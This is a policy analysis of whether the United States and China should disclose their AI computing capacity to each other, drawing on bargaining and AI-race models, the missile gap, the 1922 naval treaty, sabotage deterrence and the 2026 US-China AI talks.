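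## Deciding whether to reveal a large gap between states

True declarations would show that State A has 2.4 times State B's computing capacity, and would show a roughly sevenfold gap between the United States and China. Knowing the size of the gap could calm or alarm the weaker state, depending on what it believed before and how it could respond.

### Planning for the worst

People who favour disclosure argue that a government that doesn't know how much computing capacity its rival has will prepare for the worst. Suppose state B has 880,000 H100-equivalents and wants at least a third of state A's capacity. If B's analysts think A has between 1.5 million and 4 million, B has to plan for 4 million to be safe, so it needs 1.33 million and would have to buy about 450,000 more. If A declares its real stock of 2.14 million and B believes it, B needs only about 710,000, which it already has. B can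 then cancel the purchase, and A has no new build-up to respond to.

Ignorance can also cause wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both lose something by fighting and could divide the stakes peacefully. One of his answers is that each state has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate that strength.

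For example, A and B might be in a dispute over something worth 100. A would win a war 70 percent of the time, and the war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so both would prefer any deal that gives A between 60 and 80. But if B thinks A would win only 45 percent of the time, B will offer A at most 55, and A will do better by fighting. If A declared its chip stocks and B believed the declaration, a deal could become possible, although chips are only one part of military strength.

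Much of the formal research on ordinary arms races supports this argument. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites models in which states accumulate existing weapons and better information about a rival tends to reduce the danger.

### Reasons to keep the gap secret

Fearon's paper also gives a reason for caution. If A is growing stronger faster than B, A can promise not to exploit its future advantage, but nobody can hold A to the promise, so B may decide to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Accurate information doesn't help with this problem and could make it worse, because two honest declarations a year apart would show B how fast it was falling behind.

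B also takes a risk by disclosing. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model in which a strong state receives unreliable information about a weaker one that is arming. In that model, the strong state's estimate of how soon the weaker one will finish predicts a preventive attack better than the arming itself does. If B declared its purchase plans, it would give A that date. B might prefer to say nothing. Another study that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite found that states with a reputation for weakness tend to arm in secret to bargain for better terms.

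Checking a declaration can also endanger the state that made it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a seminar by Vaynman, explains that information that proves compliance can also reveal a state's other capabilities or its targets. In Iraq in the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of those services' buildings.

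The total would hardly help an attacker, but verifying it could help one. If B had 100 sites, the roughly 300 random checks that A needs would take A's inspectors to about 95 of them, giving A a good list of targets.

Some American officials have openly said they want this kind of insight. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that talks on AI let the United States see China's successes and failures. Without them, she said, it couldn't understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials could cite her remarks as a good reason not to declare any of their chips or computing capacity.

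### A race in which knowledge adds to the danger

The arguments so far are about war, but AI developers could also cause a disaster by cutting corners on safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger.

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
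2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s.
3. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
4. A successful winner gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

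A high μ means skill matters more than taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose if every team made its best response to the others. With two teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety level (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | μ / 2e |
| Only their own capability, x | x / (e + 1) |
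| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e |

The last formula comes from the weaker team's choice. To win, the weaker team would have to set its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's level, s, so winning is worth almost s − Δ. Losing to a successful leader is worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose more safety than that, the weaker team would overtake it.

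The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and gives the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities they might have.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | Both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

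Knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous in three of the five cases and safer in one. Complete ignorance is always safest, but it isn't realistic for states that already know how many chips they have.

These averages don't show the effect of the gap's size, which matters most to a state with a large lead. In this model, revealing the gap is safe when it is large but very dangerous when it is small. In the second row, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. If a leader with a capability of 1.6 knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If both capabilities are known and the rival is at 0.4, the leader can choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster falls to zero. If the rival is at 1.5, the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

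However, Δ is a gap in the ability to build AI, and a gap in chips can be a poor guide to it. The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public American models, so publishing the sevenfold gap in computing capacity wouldn't convince either side that the race was over.

### Adding luck

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, two states again trade safety against speed, and state i has a score of k_i, its capability minus its safety level. Its chance of winning is:

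P(i wins) = e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is low, luck matters a great deal. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and over 99 percent if m is 50.

Greater decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous because cutting corners on safety then does more to help a state win. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, knowing the rival's strength makes the race safer because each state sees that sacrificing a little safety would barely improve its chances.

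Nobody knows the value of m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is high when researchers can predict how effort will turn into progress. Scaling laws suggest a fairly high value, but Kimi K2.5's very cheap training run suggests a lower one. An official can't use this model to decide about a declaration without first judging how much chips matter.

Both models also leave out the possibility that A and B attack each other, buy more chips or lie about their capabilities. In the basic version of each, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, both states take fewer precautions, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

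Other models suggest that a large gap may not be safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a wider gap lowers the risk between moderately hostile states but raises it between very hostile ones. *The IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology. If the rewards for being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. An accurate declaration might help two states see whether their gap is in that range.

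### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union was far behind the United States in long-range missiles but pretended to be ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and that the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles by 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 of these missiles, discovered that the Soviet Union had 4.

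Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a case of ignorance causing a dangerous build-up. The dates only partly support this. The United States had over 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so it acquired about 96 percent of them after learning the truth, though some came from programmes the government had started when it still believed in the gap. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, knew the size of the Soviet stock in 1961 but could not tell from it how large the stock would be in 1965. He said in 1967 that the United States would have built fewer weapons if it had known more about Soviet plans.

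Washington also chose to reveal the real gap in public. On 21 October 1961, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. The speech ended the Soviet bluff, but it didn't cause Khrushchev to drop his deadline for a settlement over Berlin, because he had done so four days earlier.

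The following year the Soviet Union secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. Historians disagree about how much Khrushchev was trying to make up for the American lead and how much to protect Cuba from invasion. After he withdrew the missiles, the Soviet Union spent years building up its long-range force and eventually had more land-based missiles than the United States. It might have done this anyway, but the episode gives little support to the idea that a weaker state will accept a large gap once everyone knows about it.

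The way the United States revealed the gap may have mattered as much as its size. Gilpatric humiliated the Soviet government in front of its allies after it had boasted of its strength. A private exchange of figures would have given the Soviet Union less reason to respond with a dramatic gesture, but it would also have left the American public believing in the missile gap for longer.

### The Washington naval ratios

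The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 put an unequal balance among five naval powers in writing. It limited their total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. The United States and Britain were each allowed 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. Each country had to tell the others when it began building a replacement ship and give the ship's tonnage and main dimensions.

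Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, which made it hard for either to attack Japan. The treaty also stopped most battleship construction for ten years, so Japan didn't have to worry that the gap would grow.

During the conference, American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams and learned that Japan would settle for 60 percent if it had to, so the Americans refused to offer more. State B would face a similar danger if A could tell from B's list of chips how much B depended on foreign memory, because A would then learn how far it could push B.

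Although its terms were unequal, the treaty lasted until the end of 1936. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies continued their rivalry by building more of them until a second treaty limited those too in 1930. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as a national insult, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

Battleships were easy to count, so the treaty revealed little that the governments didn't already know. It is more useful as evidence of whether a state will accept a formal record of its inferiority. Japan accepted one for over a decade in exchange for security near home and a halt to the naval race. A declaration of chips alone would offer B neither benefit.

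### Deterrence by sabotage

A weaker state that learns of a large and growing gap might try to damage the leader's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that this threat could keep the peace. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his co-authors reason that no major power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI. If one state tried, the others could spy on the project, then disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres or their power supply. Because each state expects this, none should try. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities. They also see a role for inspections that could show a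 rival that no attack is necessary.

On this view, a declaration would make B less likely to attack out of a mistaken belief that A was about to pull decisively ahead. But the declared total would do little to help B decide when to act, because a dangerous project could use only a small share of A's capacity. Sabotage is also a poor way to close a gap in stocks. B would have to disable almost 60 percent of A's computing capacity to bring A down to its own level. Destroying a site with a tenth of that capacity would still leave A with 2.2 times B's capacity, down from 2.4 times.

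Several critics doubt that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that states can't observe each other's progress well enough. They might miss a breakthrough that used few chips, or attack a harmless project because it used many. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that deterrence would need clearer limits, and that rivals would have to be able to see a state crossing them in time to respond. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy attacks, while a saboteur has to act first, on evidence that may be wrong.

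Hendrycks has replied that states can learn a good deal through spying, and that deterrence doesn't require perfect information. That is true, but poor information makes mistakes in both directions more likely. A state that takes the threat of sabotage seriously should also think hard before disclosing where its largest clusters are.

### Reasons to exaggerate or hide the stock

The United States and China each have reasons to declare too much and reasons to declare too little.

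| State | Reasons to overstate | Reasons to understate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Discourage China from competing; reassure allies and investors | Make China feel less threatened; support calls at home for faster building |
| China | Suggest that export controls have failed; attract customers for Chinese chips | Hide smuggled chips; weaken the case for tighter controls |

Export controls make China's choice especially awkward because American officials could argue from a large declared stock that the controls were too loose, or from a small one that they were working and should stay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already draws conclusions from much weaker evidence than a declaration. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while China tried to build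 its own chips, and that China was "probably many years behind".

Under those conditions, China may do best to publish a total that nobody can break down, which is roughly what its industry ministry does. This lets China advertise its progress without revealing how many chips came from Huawei, legal imports or smugglers.

The United States would risk less than China by providing an exact list of its chips, because Chinese restrictions on chips pose little threat to it. But the administration would have to explain to Congress why it was telling a rival about American computing capacity while using controls to try to limit the rival's.

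### What a declaration would add to public estimates

Much about the gap is already public. Epoch AI's estimates imply that at the end of 2025 the United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies had between 1.45 million and 2.76 million, which puts the American lead between 5-fold and 10-fold. An accurate Chinese declaration would show where in that range the lead was.

Revealing the gap would add little to an assessment of which models China can build. If, as assumed earlier, the computing needed for a given model falls tenfold a year and stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, a 5-fold lead is worth about six months and a 10-fold lead about eight and a half. An official could learn more about the actual lag by testing the latest Chinese models.

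A declaration would be more useful for estimating how many AI systems China could run, since the highest figure for its stock is almost twice the lowest. It could also cover things that outsiders struggle to see, such as military clusters, chips in storage and the size of the largest connected site.

China would learn less from an American declaration, because American companies publish their accounts and often announce their largest sites. China would mainly gain a figure for secret government clusters. As the weaker state, it would therefore give up more information than it received. To make the exchange fair, the United States might have to add something China wants to know, such as how many chips it plans to license for export over the next year.

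### The 2026 talks

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but their published accounts contain no agreement to exchange figures on chips or computing capacity. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, according to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026).

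Presidents Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington later that week. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

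Bessent gave more detail before the next summit, held in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. After the summit, he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention that agreement, only Xi's call for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

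Chips remained a source of conflict. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting them remotely the week of the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists export controls among the unresolved disputes. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

Declaring chip stocks within trade talks could be a problem. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue between China and the US took place within their trade consultations. If China handed over a list of its chips there, the people receiving it would be close to those who decide which chips China may buy. The Soviet Union gave its launcher data to arms control negotiators, who had no say over its supply of missile parts. An exchange of chip data would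 probably need a separate channel, with written limits on who could see the figures and how they could use them.

### Revealing part of the gap

A state can publish everything, say nothing, or do something in between. Full publication lets researchers and companies check the figures against sales data and point out mistakes. It also makes bluffing harder. But it publicly exposes the weaker state's position, as Gilpatric's speech did, and gives politicians on both sides a number to campaign on.

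A confidential exchange would give the two governments the same information as publication would, with less public pressure and fewer company secrets revealed. The figures could still leak, and a government might leak them itself to support its side of a domestic argument. Allies and neutral states would have to trust what the two governments told them.

Declaring a broad range may not reassure a rival. If A declared only that it had between 2 million and 4 million H100-equivalents, B would still have to plan for 4 million, as it did before the declaration. If A declared 2 million to 2.5 million, B would need at most 830,000 to have a third of A's capacity, so its own 880,000 would be enough. A range has to be narrow enough to rule out the case the rival fears, and a range that narrow reveals almost as much as the exact total.

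The states could also compare their stocks without revealing either total. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s how two people can find out which is richer without disclosing their wealth. A and B could use similar cryptography to learn, for example, whether A has more than three times B's stock, and each would learn little else. The method can't detect a false input, though, so the states would need another way to check the totals.

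Disclosure in stages would let each state stop if the other misused what it had learned. A and B could begin by agreeing on definitions and a table of chip speeds, which would reveal nothing about their stocks. They could then exchange totals that were two years old. If A's stock had tripled each year, its old total would be a ninth of the current one and of little use to B's planners. But B could compare the old total with its intelligence from that time to judge whether A was honest. The two states could then exchange current totals and the size of their largest clusters, followed by lists by chip model.

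| Form of disclosure | What B learns about A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Current stock by chip model | Public pressure to respond to the gap |
| Confidential exchange | The same | Leaks; other states have to take it on trust |
| Range of 2 to 4 million | Too little to change B's plans | B still prepares for 4 million |
| Range of 2 to 2.5 million | Nearly the exact total | Almost as revealing as full figures |
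| Stages | Old totals first, current ones later | May stall before the useful stages |

For the United States and China, a confidential exchange in stages seems least risky. The United States could go first at each stage, because it has less to hide and its lead is already public. It would have more reason to go first if it found that Chinese planners were overestimating its stock. If they were underestimating it, learning its true size might prompt them to buy more chips, so Washington would do better to offer some limit on its own growth at the same time, as the naval powers did in 1922.
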